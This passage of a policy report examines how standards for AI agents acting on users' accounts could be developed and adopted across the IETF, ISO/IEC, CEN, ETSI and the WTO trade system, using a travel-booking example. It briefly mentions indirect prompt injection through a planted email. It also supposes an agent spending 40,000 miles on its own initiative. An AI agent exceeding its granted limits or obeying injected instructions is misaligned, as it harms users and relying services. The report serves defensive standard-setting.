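Two other IETF groups are relevant. Web Bot Auth, which the IETF's steering group formed on 23 October 2025 (IESG's *WG Action*, 2025), is developing a way for automated visitors to prove to a website who operates them, which is what Amazon wanted from Muse. The other group, on discovering agents, was chartered in October 2026. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits its work to finding an agent and learning how to reach it, and leaves identity and trust to others.

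A third proposal, for a group on how agents talk to each other, shows that the IETF can be slow too. At a session in Vienna on 23 July 2026, participants favoured creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, Forkast reported. Neither count is binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists, according to its *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The disagreement over scope may still delay a standard.

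### The OpenID Foundation, FIDO, the W3C and the Europeans

The OpenID Foundation and FIDO cover narrower subjects and have people with the right expertise. The OpenID Foundation wrote CIBA, the approval prompt, and AuthZEN, the policy interface, both described earlier. FIDO is still developing its specifications for agent payments.

The W3C's agent work is at an early stage. The draft charter of the W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group covers identity, delegation and logs. Community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards, so a drafter should not cite them as such.

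In 2025, ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in general, based on a British government code. It is also writing standards under the Cyber Resilience Act for particular products, including browsers and password managers, and many agents work through one or both. JTC 21's standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, will matter for an agent that screens job applicants but not for the travel agent.

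### Where the mandates overlap

Agent identity alone is now covered by two IETF groups, at least five ITU-T items, the ITU focus group, a W3C community group and FIDO. According to the slides for the IETF's Vienna session, the place to discuss identity was WIMSE, with authorisation going to the OAuth group, and MCP and Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation. The organisers can coordinate with this work, according to the same slides, but "cannot direct it".

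Standards committees formally coordinate through liaison statements, letters in which one committee tells another what it is doing and asks for comments or action. In its June letter, ITU-T asked the IETF's steering group to map its work against SG17's 25 items in a table, to avoid duplication, and to reply by 31 August. ITU-T also proposed X.dpidm-aAI as a first candidate for a common approach to identity for humans and agents. On 30 July SG17 approved a similar letter to the OpenID Foundation and another to SC 27 and SC 42, ITU-T's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026).

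These letters keep people informed, but they come too late to prevent much duplication. SG17 started 17 new work items about two weeks before it asked the IETF where their work overlapped. Neither organisation can make the other stop duplicate work.

Better methods include writing exclusions into a group's charter, as the IETF's discovery group did with identity and the ITU focus group did with protocols, and reusing a finished text. In June SG17 settled the text of a Recommendation based on FAPI 2.0, the OpenID Foundation's stricter profile of OAuth for high-risk services such as banking. A country that wants an ITU reference and a company that wants working software can then use the same rules, provided that any change to one version is also made to the other.

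A joint working group is better still, since both committees then have to agree on one document. SC 42 has one with SC 7 on testing and one with ISO's conformity assessment committee, but with SC 27 it has only an "enhanced liaison", as described in its plan. Standards for agents that spend money from users' accounts need expertise in both AI and security, so it would be sensible for a national body to ask for a joint group between SC 42 and SC 27.

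### Matching the travel agent's requirements to bodies

No single body should get the whole standard. These are the most natural homes for its parts.

| Requirement for the Lisbon trip | Body | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each request shows the user, the agent and its limits | IETF | It maintains OAuth, and its new charter covers agents |
| The agent identifies itself to the airline's website | IETF | Web Bot Auth exists for this |
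| "600 euros" means the same at every airline, taxes included | IATA, the airlines' trade association | It already maintains formats for selling tickets |
| The user signs her purchase limits on a trusted screen | FIDO | Banks, card networks and the authors of AP2 are there |
| A monthly allowance holds across several card purchases | EMVCo | The card networks would have to run the shared count |
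| The airline can put a request to a separate policy program | OpenID Foundation | It already publishes the interface |
| A server checks permission on every tool call | MCP project | The server's developers will read that document first |
| No valid decision, no action; what the log contains; withdrawal of access | SC 27 | Auditors already work from its standards |
| How to run and report attack tests | SC 42, with SC 7 | The testing series is there |
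| How to build a certification scheme | SC 42, with ISO's conformity assessment committee | The guide is already in draft |
| Refunds for overspending | None | This is for contracts and national law |

The assignment to SC 27 is the most debatable. ITU-T could probably finish sooner, its text would be free, and X.S-AIAI already aims to cover every party to a call. However, companies already pay auditors to check them against ISO/IEC 27001, and European bodies routinely adopt ISO/IEC texts, so SC 27 is on balance the better permanent home. It has no such project yet, and judging by 27090, the wait would probably be about four years. In the meantime, a drafter can put the same clauses into a national standard and contribute them to X.S-AIAI. The wording should match in both places to avoid creating another overlap.

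Splitting the work leaves some requirements without an owner, such as the rule that the airline count bookings across every token issued under one consent. The IETF might regard this rule as the airline's business because it isn't a token format, and EMVCo's shared count would cover card payments but not miles. The OAuth group is still the best place to raise it, since the group writes security advice for services that accept tokens and now has agents in its charter. If the group declines, the rule should go into the SC 27 text, where an auditor can test it by renewing a token and trying to buy a second ticket.

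## Taking a national standard to an international body

After a country publishes its own standard for agents that act on users' accounts, its national standards body may want SC 27 to turn the clauses on refusals, logs and withdrawal of access into an international standard. Most of the work comes before the first vote. A proposal will probably fail if it repeats an existing standard or if only one country wants it.

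### Mapping the text with a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one standard onto those of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published one linking NIST's AI risk framework to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. A later NIST guide to such mappings lists five possible relations between two requirements: they are equal, the first contains the second, the second contains the first, they overlap, or they are unrelated.

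For the Lisbon trip, a crosswalk would include OAuth's extensions and ETSI's EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI systems.

| National clause | Nearest existing text | Relation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets only the permissions its task needs | EN 304 223 | Overlap: it binds those who build and run the AI system, not the airline | Reuse the wording and add the airline |
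| Each request shows both the user and the agent | OAuth token exchange | Overlap: the format allows both names but does not require them | Cite the format, propose the duty |
| Access ends within ten minutes of withdrawal | OAuth token revocation | Overlap: it provides a way to cancel a token but sets no deadline for withdrawals | Propose the duty |
| The service refuses any call without a valid policy decision | None | Unrelated | Propose new text |
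| The provider refunds overspending | None | Unrelated | Keep it at home |

Clauses with similar wording can bind different parties, as the permissions clause shows, so each row should name who must comply. It also helps to compare documents of the same kind. Consumer Reports' *Interpreting IoT Labels from Around the Globe* maps security rules for connected devices and separates provisions, which set out requirements, from labelling schemes, which set the criteria for awarding a label.

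### Separating technical requirements from national policy

The refund clause stays in the national standard because it determines who pays, which countries decide differently. Duties to notify a particular regulator or to store logs inside the country also stay there. A clause that obliges the airline to enforce a recorded limit can work in any country.

Some clauses mix the two. For example, a ten-minute limit may suit airlines in one country but not in another. The international text could say "The service shall end access within the period stated in the consent" and let each country set a maximum.

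Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, a committee should ask before proposing work whether one solution can serve the world's major markets, either as it stands or with a few justified options. If it can't, the project should not go ahead as an international standard. Options must stay a minority of the requirements. Both the Directives and the WTO agreement favor performance requirements over design requirements.

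### Finding countries that will send experts

Under the Directives, two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a new project. Participating members, or P-members, are the countries that have committed to take an active part in a committee. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those that approve must also nominate experts to do the drafting. This rule applies to SC 42, which has 49 P-members. If the vote succeeds but too few countries nominate experts, the proposer can ask for a four-week ballot to find more.

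The proposer should therefore line up five countries before it submits anything. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it already has a framework for agents. So are the five countries whose cyber agencies wrote the joint guidance of May 2026, but they all speak English and share intelligence, so a proposal from them alone would look like the work of a bloc. Including Japan, Brazil or Kenya would improve its chances more than including the fifth member of that group.

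An outside non-profit membership body with "category A" liaison status can also propose new work and comment on drafts, though it can't vote. If support is still uncertain, the committee can register a preliminary work item, which gives it up to 24 months to find out whether a common solution exists.

### Choosing a route

On 5 October 2026, a single 36-month limit replaced the three development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, according to a May circular (ISO, 2026). One Adoption Process also replaced the "fast track" for existing standards and the JTC 1 route for publicly available specifications. Many guides still describe the old rules, and the proposals ISO (2026) listed in July still carry the old track labels.

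| Route | To start | To publish | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New international standard | Two thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from four or five countries | Two thirds of P-members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 36 months to reach the final approval stage, with one extension of up to 12 |
| Adoption of an existing document | Two thirds of P-members voting, in a four-week ballot | The same double threshold, in a 12-week ballot | No technical changes on the way |
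| Technical Specification | As for a new standard | Two thirds of P-members voting | 36 months, no extension |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Simple majority, plus experts | Simple majority | Expires after six years at most |

The Adoption Process can appeal to a country with a finished text because any participating member may propose an existing document with the publishing organisation's consent. Members vote on the text as it stands. If their comments call for immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer chose beforehand to let the text continue as an ordinary project. A drafter should choose that option. The process suits texts that people in several countries already use, and a new agent standard isn't one yet.

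Industry bodies used the old JTC 1 route in much the same way. In 2024 ISO and IEC published the OpenID Foundation's main login specifications after the Foundation submitted them. An organisation that wants to do this now applies to a committee for "Recognized Submitter" status, which requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. It must submit its first document within six months unless it gets an extension.

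A PAS, despite the similar name, is a type of publication and still exists. It seems the best first step for the clauses on refusals and withdrawal of access, because it needs only a simple majority and its expiry date forces the committee to review it. However, the Directives allow competing PAS documents on one subject, so a rival group of countries could publish a different one. Technical Specifications are slower to produce and can also compete with each other. Only a full international standard rules out later specifications that conflict with it.

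### The agreements with Europe

Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can vote on the same draft at the same time, so one text becomes both an international and a European standard. ISO leads by default, and CEN can lead only if a majority of the participating members outside CEN agree.

In 2025 CEN adopted 62 existing ISO publications, while ISO adopted nine from CEN, according to CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). Another 375 ISO publications that year were joint with CEN. A European country that wants a worldwide standard should therefore propose it at ISO with a parallel vote in CEN, instead of finishing it in Europe and then taking it to ISO.

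IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement. According to SESEC's *Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements*, CENELEC offers its proposals for new work to IEC and never leads a joint project.

The agreements also matter to countries outside Europe. KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, from a German body that follows standards on workplace safety, explains that once CEN or CENELEC adopts an international standard, its members must publish it unchanged and withdraw conflicting national standards. Japan could thus get its text into every CEN member's catalogue through an international standard, without a seat in CEN. ETSI is not a party to either agreement, so its standards have no such path to ISO.

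### Answering comments and winning the ballots

An ordinary project goes through four rounds in which countries vote or comment. At their shortest standard lengths, the rounds last 12 weeks for the proposal (eight if the chair agrees), eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and six for the final draft. That is 38 weeks, not counting drafting.

The committee draft stage is the main chance to change the text, and the committee must respond to every comment. For example, one country might object that its airlines check tokens without contacting a central server and so can't end access within ten minutes. The committee can reject the objection, but the country may then vote against the next draft. A better answer is to let airlines issue tokens that expire within ten minutes, which ends access in time without a central check.

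The chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto.

At the enquiry stage, a country may not make a yes vote conditional on changes to the draft. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote no and give technical reasons, without which the vote doesn't count. Some early votes against are therefore requests for amendments, and the proposer can win those countries over.

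To pass, a draft needs votes in favour from two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 40 participating members vote and no other countries do, 27 votes in favour meet the first test, but the 13 against are 32.5% of the total, so the draft fails. It needs 30 in favour, so 11 opponents can block it. Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, failed both tests in its first fast-track ballot in 2007, with 17 of 32 participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. Its supporters revised the text and won in 2008. An adoption under the new rules would not allow such a revision.

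Nobody can make technical changes at the final vote. A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the enquiry stage by month 30, or by a later deadline if it has an extension. ISO/IEC 27090, which took about four years, would probably have needed an extension.

### How a British code for devices spread

In October 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. It had 13 guidelines, beginning with a ban on default passwords shared by every unit of a product. According to the UK government's *ETSI industry standard based on the Code of Practice*, ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, twenty months after the code was published.

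An ETSI specification needs approval only from ETSI's own members, so the British text had an international number within four months. The European standard then went through comments and voting by national standards organisations, which took more than a year and gave other governments a reason to treat it as their own.

The UK also worked with governments outside Europe. Its *Government response to consultation Regulatory proposals for consumer IoT security* describes how it supported ETSI's work while agreeing a shared commitment on device security with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

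ETSI lists Finland's certification scheme, Germany's label, Singapore's labelling scheme and an Indian code of practice among the national schemes based on the standard or its predecessor. In October 2025 the UK and eight other countries, including Singapore, Japan, Germany and Australia, launched a Global Cyber Security Labelling Initiative. The UK government expects it to open more markets to devices that meet common safety standards.

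Britain's own law came late and included little of the code. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords and required manufacturers to provide a contact point for reporting flaws and state a minimum period of security updates. Even these rules needed long preparation. In *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation*, the code's author recalls discussing with officials in January 2020 what they meant by "password".

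The text probably spread mainly because it was a short list of outcomes. Manufacturers could meet the password rule in many ways, and countries could base a label, a certificate or a law on the text. The case is weaker evidence that devices became safer, since a count of schemes doesn't measure break-ins. The text also did not go through ISO or IEC, which published their own baseline for connected devices, ISO/IEC 27402, in 2023.

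### The same path for AI security

The UK used the same method for its voluntary code for the cyber security of AI, published on 31 January 2025. ETSI issued it as TS 104 223 that April and as EN 304 223 in December. The process took 11 months, about half as long as it did for the device code. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, so part of its content already had support abroad.

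It sets out 13 principles across five stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Developers and operators have to assess threats, protect and document their data and models, test before release, supply security updates, monitor the system and dispose of data properly at the end. The risks ETSI (2026) names include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which is how the planted email worked in the Lisbon example.

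Two of its provisions apply directly to agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor could use this provision to fault a travel-booking agent that has access to a user's whole mailbox. Operators must also log what the system and its users do.

EN 304 223 has no further rules on account access, such as rules for recording a user's consent, enforcing a spending limit across several tokens or withdrawing authority from a chain of agents. A relying service, such as an airline, has duties under the standard only if it runs its own AI system. A national drafter should cite EN 304 223 for the agent provider's general security and write separate clauses for the relying service.

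National adoption of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is so far weak evidence of demand, because national bodies in the European system routinely adopt European standards. Estonia's catalogue has listed it as valid since 31 December 2025, and Serbia published it in March 2026. The Estonian entry links it to no EU directive or regulation, so complying with it gives no presumption of meeting the AI Act.

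### How China's WAPI standard failed

In 2003 China published a national standard for wireless networks with its own security method, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). China had good reason to want one, because researchers had already broken WEP, the protection then built into Wi-Fi. But it also made WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold there, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004, and gave the secret encryption algorithm only to selected Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, to sell its products in China.

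Intel said it would not meet the deadline. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative protested in a joint letter. At trade talks in April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and to take its standard to international bodies.

By then WAPI had a rival in 802.11i, the engineering association IEEE's own fix for Wi-Fi security, finished in 2004. Both texts went to a fast-track ballot in JTC 1, which closed in March 2006. Members approved 802.11i, while WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds approval it needed. China complained that the IEEE's supporters had lobbied unfairly, and a later attempt to standardise WAPI also failed.

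WAPI might have lost even if its cipher had been public, because 802.11i worked with the existing Wi-Fi standard and the industry was already building it into products. But keeping the cipher secret gave opponents a technical objection that nobody could answer. China published it only in January 2006, about two months before the ballot closed, which left cryptographers little time to examine it. The same cipher, now called SM4, entered an ISO/IEC encryption standard in 2021, after years of public study.

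For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to require every foreign AI travel agent to use a national identity service or token format before anyone abroad could inspect it. Making compliance a condition of sale also turns a technical disagreement into a trade dispute, which gives foreign governments a reason to oppose the text whatever its quality.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI was then called, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, the date given by Werner (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*. It has three strands:

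- industry-led standards for agents, and US leadership in international standards bodies;
- open-source protocols, developed and maintained by their communities;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page puts the aim more bluntly, as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has so far produced mostly consultation and guidance, none of it a text that other countries could vote on. It incorporated the roughly 80 filings on agent security and the identity project at NCCoE, and NIST's ten design tenets followed in October. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) also mentions listening sessions on sector-specific obstacles.

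Americans chaired and managed SC 42 as of November 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and an American nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029 (ISO, *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026*, 2026). A chair judges consensus and can skip the committee draft, which gives the chair influence over pace. But chairs have no vote, and the United States has only one vote, like every other member. NIST also can't submit a proposal to ISO directly. ANSI, the private body that represents the United States there, has to submit it.

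The initiative avoids WAPI's worst errors because its guidance is public and voluntary. The British codes spread abroad because they were short texts that other governments could adopt almost unchanged, and the initiative has no such text. The tenets come closest, but they are too general. Talk of dominance is also a poor way to recruit the four other countries that an ISO/IEC proposal needs. However, approval under the Directives depends on experts and votes, and countries with a strong interest in safe agents may overlook such talk.

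The strand on open protocols has better prospects. American companies already write many of the drafts at the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the MCP project, and they can put a format into use through their products without a national ballot. That would give the United States a lot of influence over how agents identify themselves, but much less over which agent requests an airline must refuse. To influence those rules, ANSI would need a project in SC 27. If it submitted a proposal in January 2027 and won the ballot that spring, the committee would have until about spring 2030 to bring a text to the final vote.

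## Bringing an international standard into national law

An ISO/IEC standard, including any that SC 27 publishes for AI agents, binds nobody until a country acts on it, which usually takes two steps. First, the national standards body publishes it as a national standard, which is still voluntary. Then a legislature, a regulator or a government buyer gives some or all of it legal or commercial force.

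### Identical, modified or not equivalent

ISO/IEC Guide 21, which sets the rules for the first step, distinguishes three ways a national text can relate to an international one. For example, an international clause might read, "The service shall end the agent's access within the period stated in the user's consent."

| Form | National text | What the national body must do | Consequence for an airline with a test report on the international text |
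|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (IDT) | The same sentence, possibly translated | Limit changes to editorial ones, such as a decimal comma | The report still serves |
| Modified (MOD) | The same sentence, plus "and in any case within ten minutes" | Mark the change and explain it | It needs one extra test |
| Not equivalent (NEQ) | "The service shall take reasonable steps to end access on request" | Nothing further | It has to compare the texts line by line |

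Under the guide, the third form does not count as adoption. A country that keeps most of a standard but drops a few clauses without disclosing it also falls into that category, so listing deviations accurately is worthwhile.

European countries have less choice because CEN and CENELEC require their members to publish European standards unchanged. This rule applies even to members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Slovenia's standards institute also publishes drafts unchanged. The Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on AI cybersecurity, is marked on its cover as identical to the European text.

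A country can make part of an international standard legally binding without adopting the standard faithfully. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, Australia has required makers of connected consumer devices to meet rules based on ETSI EN 303 645 since 4 March 2026. Those rules cover passwords, reporting of flaws and update periods, a small part of the European standard. As an adoption of that standard they would be "not equivalent", but manufacturers must obey them.

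A legislator who cites a standard instead of copying it must also decide whether to name an edition. A dated reference may become outdated as agents change, while an undated one lets an international committee change national law by issuing a new edition, which many legal systems restrict.

### What the WTO agreement requires

Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires countries to use international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. A country therefore cannot ignore a good clause on ending access because it dislikes the clause on logs. The article excuses a country from using a standard or part of it that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. A country whose airlines check tokens without contacting a central server might use the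 technological exception to reject a clause that assumes such a server.

The agreement lists national security among its legitimate objectives, alongside preventing deception and protecting health, safety and the environment. A regulation that pursues national security still may not restrict trade more than that objective requires. A government that requires AI agents booking officials' travel to run on domestic servers can argue that a standard on spending limits does not protect against espionage. It would have difficulty using espionage to justify its own token format for agents that book holidays.

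The older trade agreement on goods has a broader exception for essential security interests. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether the conditions for that exception were met. It is unsettled whether the exception also applies to the agreement on technical barriers. That agreement's preamble recognises essential security interests, and Article 10.8.3 lets members withhold information to protect them, but it has no similar general exception.

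### Sardines, tuna and the meaning of "international standard"

*EC – Sardines* (2002) shows what "as a basis" means. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, caught mainly in the Atlantic and Mediterranean. Peru cans a Pacific species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, allowed such fish to be sold as "X sardines", where X is a country, an area or the species. The European Communities replied that Codex had not adopted this standard by consensus, and that their regulation did use the part of the standard on the European species.

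The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It held that the agreement covers standards adopted without consensus, and that a regulation based on a standard must have a very strong and very close relationship to it and cannot contradict it. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would be effective and appropriate. It succeeded, partly because the evidence did not show that most European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European species. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

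Suppose an international standard for agents requires a service to refuse any action outside the user's recorded limits. A national law that let airlines accept fares up to 10% over the user's limit would contradict it. A law that kept the refusal and added a phone confirmation above 300 euros would be much easier to defend, though it might lose the agreement's presumption in favour of regulations that follow the international standard.

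In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body decided what kind of body can write an international standard. The United States denied its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets. Mexico's fleet fished that way under a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which defined "dolphin-safe" to allow the method if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that an international standardising body must have recognised activities in standardisation and be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The dolphin agreement was not open in this way, because new countries could join only by invitation, which the existing parties had to approve by consensus.

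The case is also a warning to anyone planning a label for secure agents. Companies could sell tuna in the United States without the dolphin-safe label, but US law allowed no other way to make a dolphin-safe claim, so the Appellate Body treated the scheme as a mandatory technical regulation. If a government reserved the words "secure agent" for products meeting its own criteria, its label could be treated the same way.

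### Whether an IETF specification would qualify

No WTO ruling has decided whether an internet specification counts as an international standard. The IETF has a good case, because its open participation, public drafts and rough consensus fit the principles that WTO members agreed in 2000 for international standards, which include transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. A critic could object that the IETF has no membership to open to "relevant bodies", because nobody joins as a country's representative, but this seems a formal objection, since a national standards body can send whomever it likes.

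The bodies behind agent payments have a weaker claim to be international standards bodies. Six card networks own EMVCo, and outsiders can comment but not decide, so it looks more like the dolphin agreement than like ISO. FIDO admits companies worldwide for a fee, so its status would depend largely on whether a panel regarded the fee and the seats on its board as barriers. The project's maintainers make the decisions for the Model Context Protocol. Developers may well follow its specification, but the specification may still give a government no protection in a trade dispute.

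An AI travel agent that runs online may count as a service, in which case the WTO's agreement on services applies instead. Under that agreement, a panel judging a country's technical standards takes into account the international standards the country applies, provided they come from bodies open to all WTO members. This is a much weaker duty than having to use international standards as the basis for national ones.

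Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided. Even so, the cases above are still the best guide to what other governments will accept as a fair objection. If a clause needs the support of trade law, submitting the finished industry text to ISO/IEC, as the OpenID Foundation did, removes most of the doubt.

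### The European route, step by step

In the EU, a technical standard gains legal effect through a fixed procedure. The first AI Act standard to complete it is EN 18286, on quality management.

1. The Commission sends a request. It issued M/593 to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and later amended it as M/613 to fit the final law.
2. The joint committee, JTC 21, drafts. It may write a new standard, adopt an international one or adapt one.
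3. National bodies comment and vote. The enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, as Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, records. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. A formal vote on the final text normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish, and their members issue the text at home. In Estonia, for example, the national body EVS lists it as EVS-EN 18286.
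5. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

The last step gives a standard its legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the text a harmonised standard in July, but a provider relying on it in August had no presumption of conformity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that since October, regulators presume that a provider following EN 18286, such as one offering an agent that ranks job applicants, meets Article 17, the Act's quality management duty. An authority can still rebut this presumption, which does not cover the Act's other articles.

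Providers do not have to use the standard and can work from the text of the law instead. According to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu, those that do so get no presumption of conformity and have to make their own case that they comply.

The request took about 41 months to produce one cited standard. According to Nannini and colleagues, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let six of the most delayed drafts skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. This did not speed up the work enough to meet the original deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, lists late standards as one reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected.

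Under the Act, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no citation is expected, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself. Following them gives the same presumption, and a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, the German commission published a critical assessment of this instrument in 2024. Common specifications bypass the national ballots and the public enquiry, where small countries and trade unions have their say, but the possibility that the Commission will step in gives slow committees a reason to finish.

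On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation for the whole EU standard-setting system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. It would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, which might be the most useful change for agents because the working specifications for delegated login come from the IETF and the OpenID Foundation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

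### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have been quicker than writing EN 18286, but the two documents have different purposes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is product safety law and requires each high-risk system to meet fixed requirements when it reaches the market. According to Smith, "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the Act.

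CEN's enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), makes this point in its definitions and distinguishes its approach from that of ISO 9001, whose idea of quality includes customers' expectations. An employer may be delighted with an agent that produces a shortlist in a minute, but the agent fails the European test if it discriminates against older applicants.

A foreign government could object that the EU should have based its standard on ISO/IEC 42001. The WTO agreement's code of practice for standards bodies contains a duty much like Article 2.4, but lets a body depart from an international standard that gives insufficient protection. This exception is the EU's obvious defence, and it looks like a good one. The burden falls on providers, because a company in Kenya with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity in Europe. An annex that matches the clauses of the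 two standards should at least save the company from starting again.

JTC 21 is open to some international texts. Its programme includes an ISO/IEC standard on logging for AI systems, and event logs can serve much the same purpose in Europe as elsewhere.

### What the European texts contain for agents

Neither text was written for AI travel agents, and both are aimed mainly at high-risk systems. Still, the draft of EN 18286 that went to enquiry has clauses on suppliers and on changes to a system after release, under which a provider would have to deal with a model maker's update. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, taken from the Act, includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider has to consider other people's agents as well as its own users.

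The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further behind. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, with German comments due by 15 July, and cannot yet be cited as a European standard. A national drafter could still borrow its definition of *indirect prompt injection*, which describes the planted email exactly, and its clauses on what a tester should assume the attacker knows, when to test again, and what counts as acceptable.

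The treatment of generative AI is thin, however. Data poisoning gets separate subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. Threats to generative models, which would cover most agents, get about one page with no subsections. (For data poisoning the draft takes over a definition from ISO/IEC 27090 and notes its changes, a small example of modified adoption.)

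The draft's scope excludes most of what this report's example needs. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity, including stolen tokens, excessive permissions and an airline that checks nothing. It addresses attacks by malicious third parties, so it also does not cover an agent that spends 40,000 miles on its own initiative. Nannini and colleagues, working from January's drafts, argue that the Act's cybersecurity article itself requires privilege limits that are enforced outside the model. They also note that OWASP's list of threats to agents came too late for the drafters to use, and quote a forecast by the Future Society, a non-profit, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", which looks right for account access.

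The Cyber Resilience Act is the more relevant law for the travel agent. The first standard supporting it appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the Official Journal citation. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, in which case the agency must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals procedure and use of consensus. It also allows agencies to use other voluntary standards where those suit better.

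An American agency could cite an IETF specification in a rule through its usual rulemaking. In the EU, only a European standard from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI can become a harmonised standard, although the Commission can approve outside specifications for use in public procurement and has done so for several from the IETF. But in the US, a standard gets legal force one agency at a time, so the transport department might require airlines to enforce limits on agents while the banking regulators did nothing. An agency that incorporates a standard by reference must also name the edition, so each update needs a new rule.

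Governments can often adopt a standard faster through purchasing rules than through legislation. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade does not cover specifications a government writes for its own purchases, which come under a separate procurement agreement that only some members have signed. A purchasing rule can therefore be stricter and more unusual than a law that applies to everyone.

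FIPS 140, the U.S. federal standard for cryptographic modules, shows how a government purchasing rule can spread internationally. NIST wrote it for equipment bought by federal agencies. ISO and IEC based an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, on its second version. When NIST issued the third version in 2019, it referred to the ISO/IEC text and published its own modifications separately. Manufacturers worldwide seek validation because federal customers require it, and many private buyers ask for it too. An American standard for AI agents could spread the same way, with agencies agreeing to buy only AI travel agents whose limits an airline can enforce.

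### Paying to read the law

The third version of FIPS 140 had the side effect of moving the detailed requirements from a free government document to one that ISO sells. Any law that relies on a standard with a price likewise puts requirements in a document that readers have to buy. The draft of prEN 18282 costs at least 149.80 euros in Germany, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and a reader pays that to comment on a text that may soon have legal effect.

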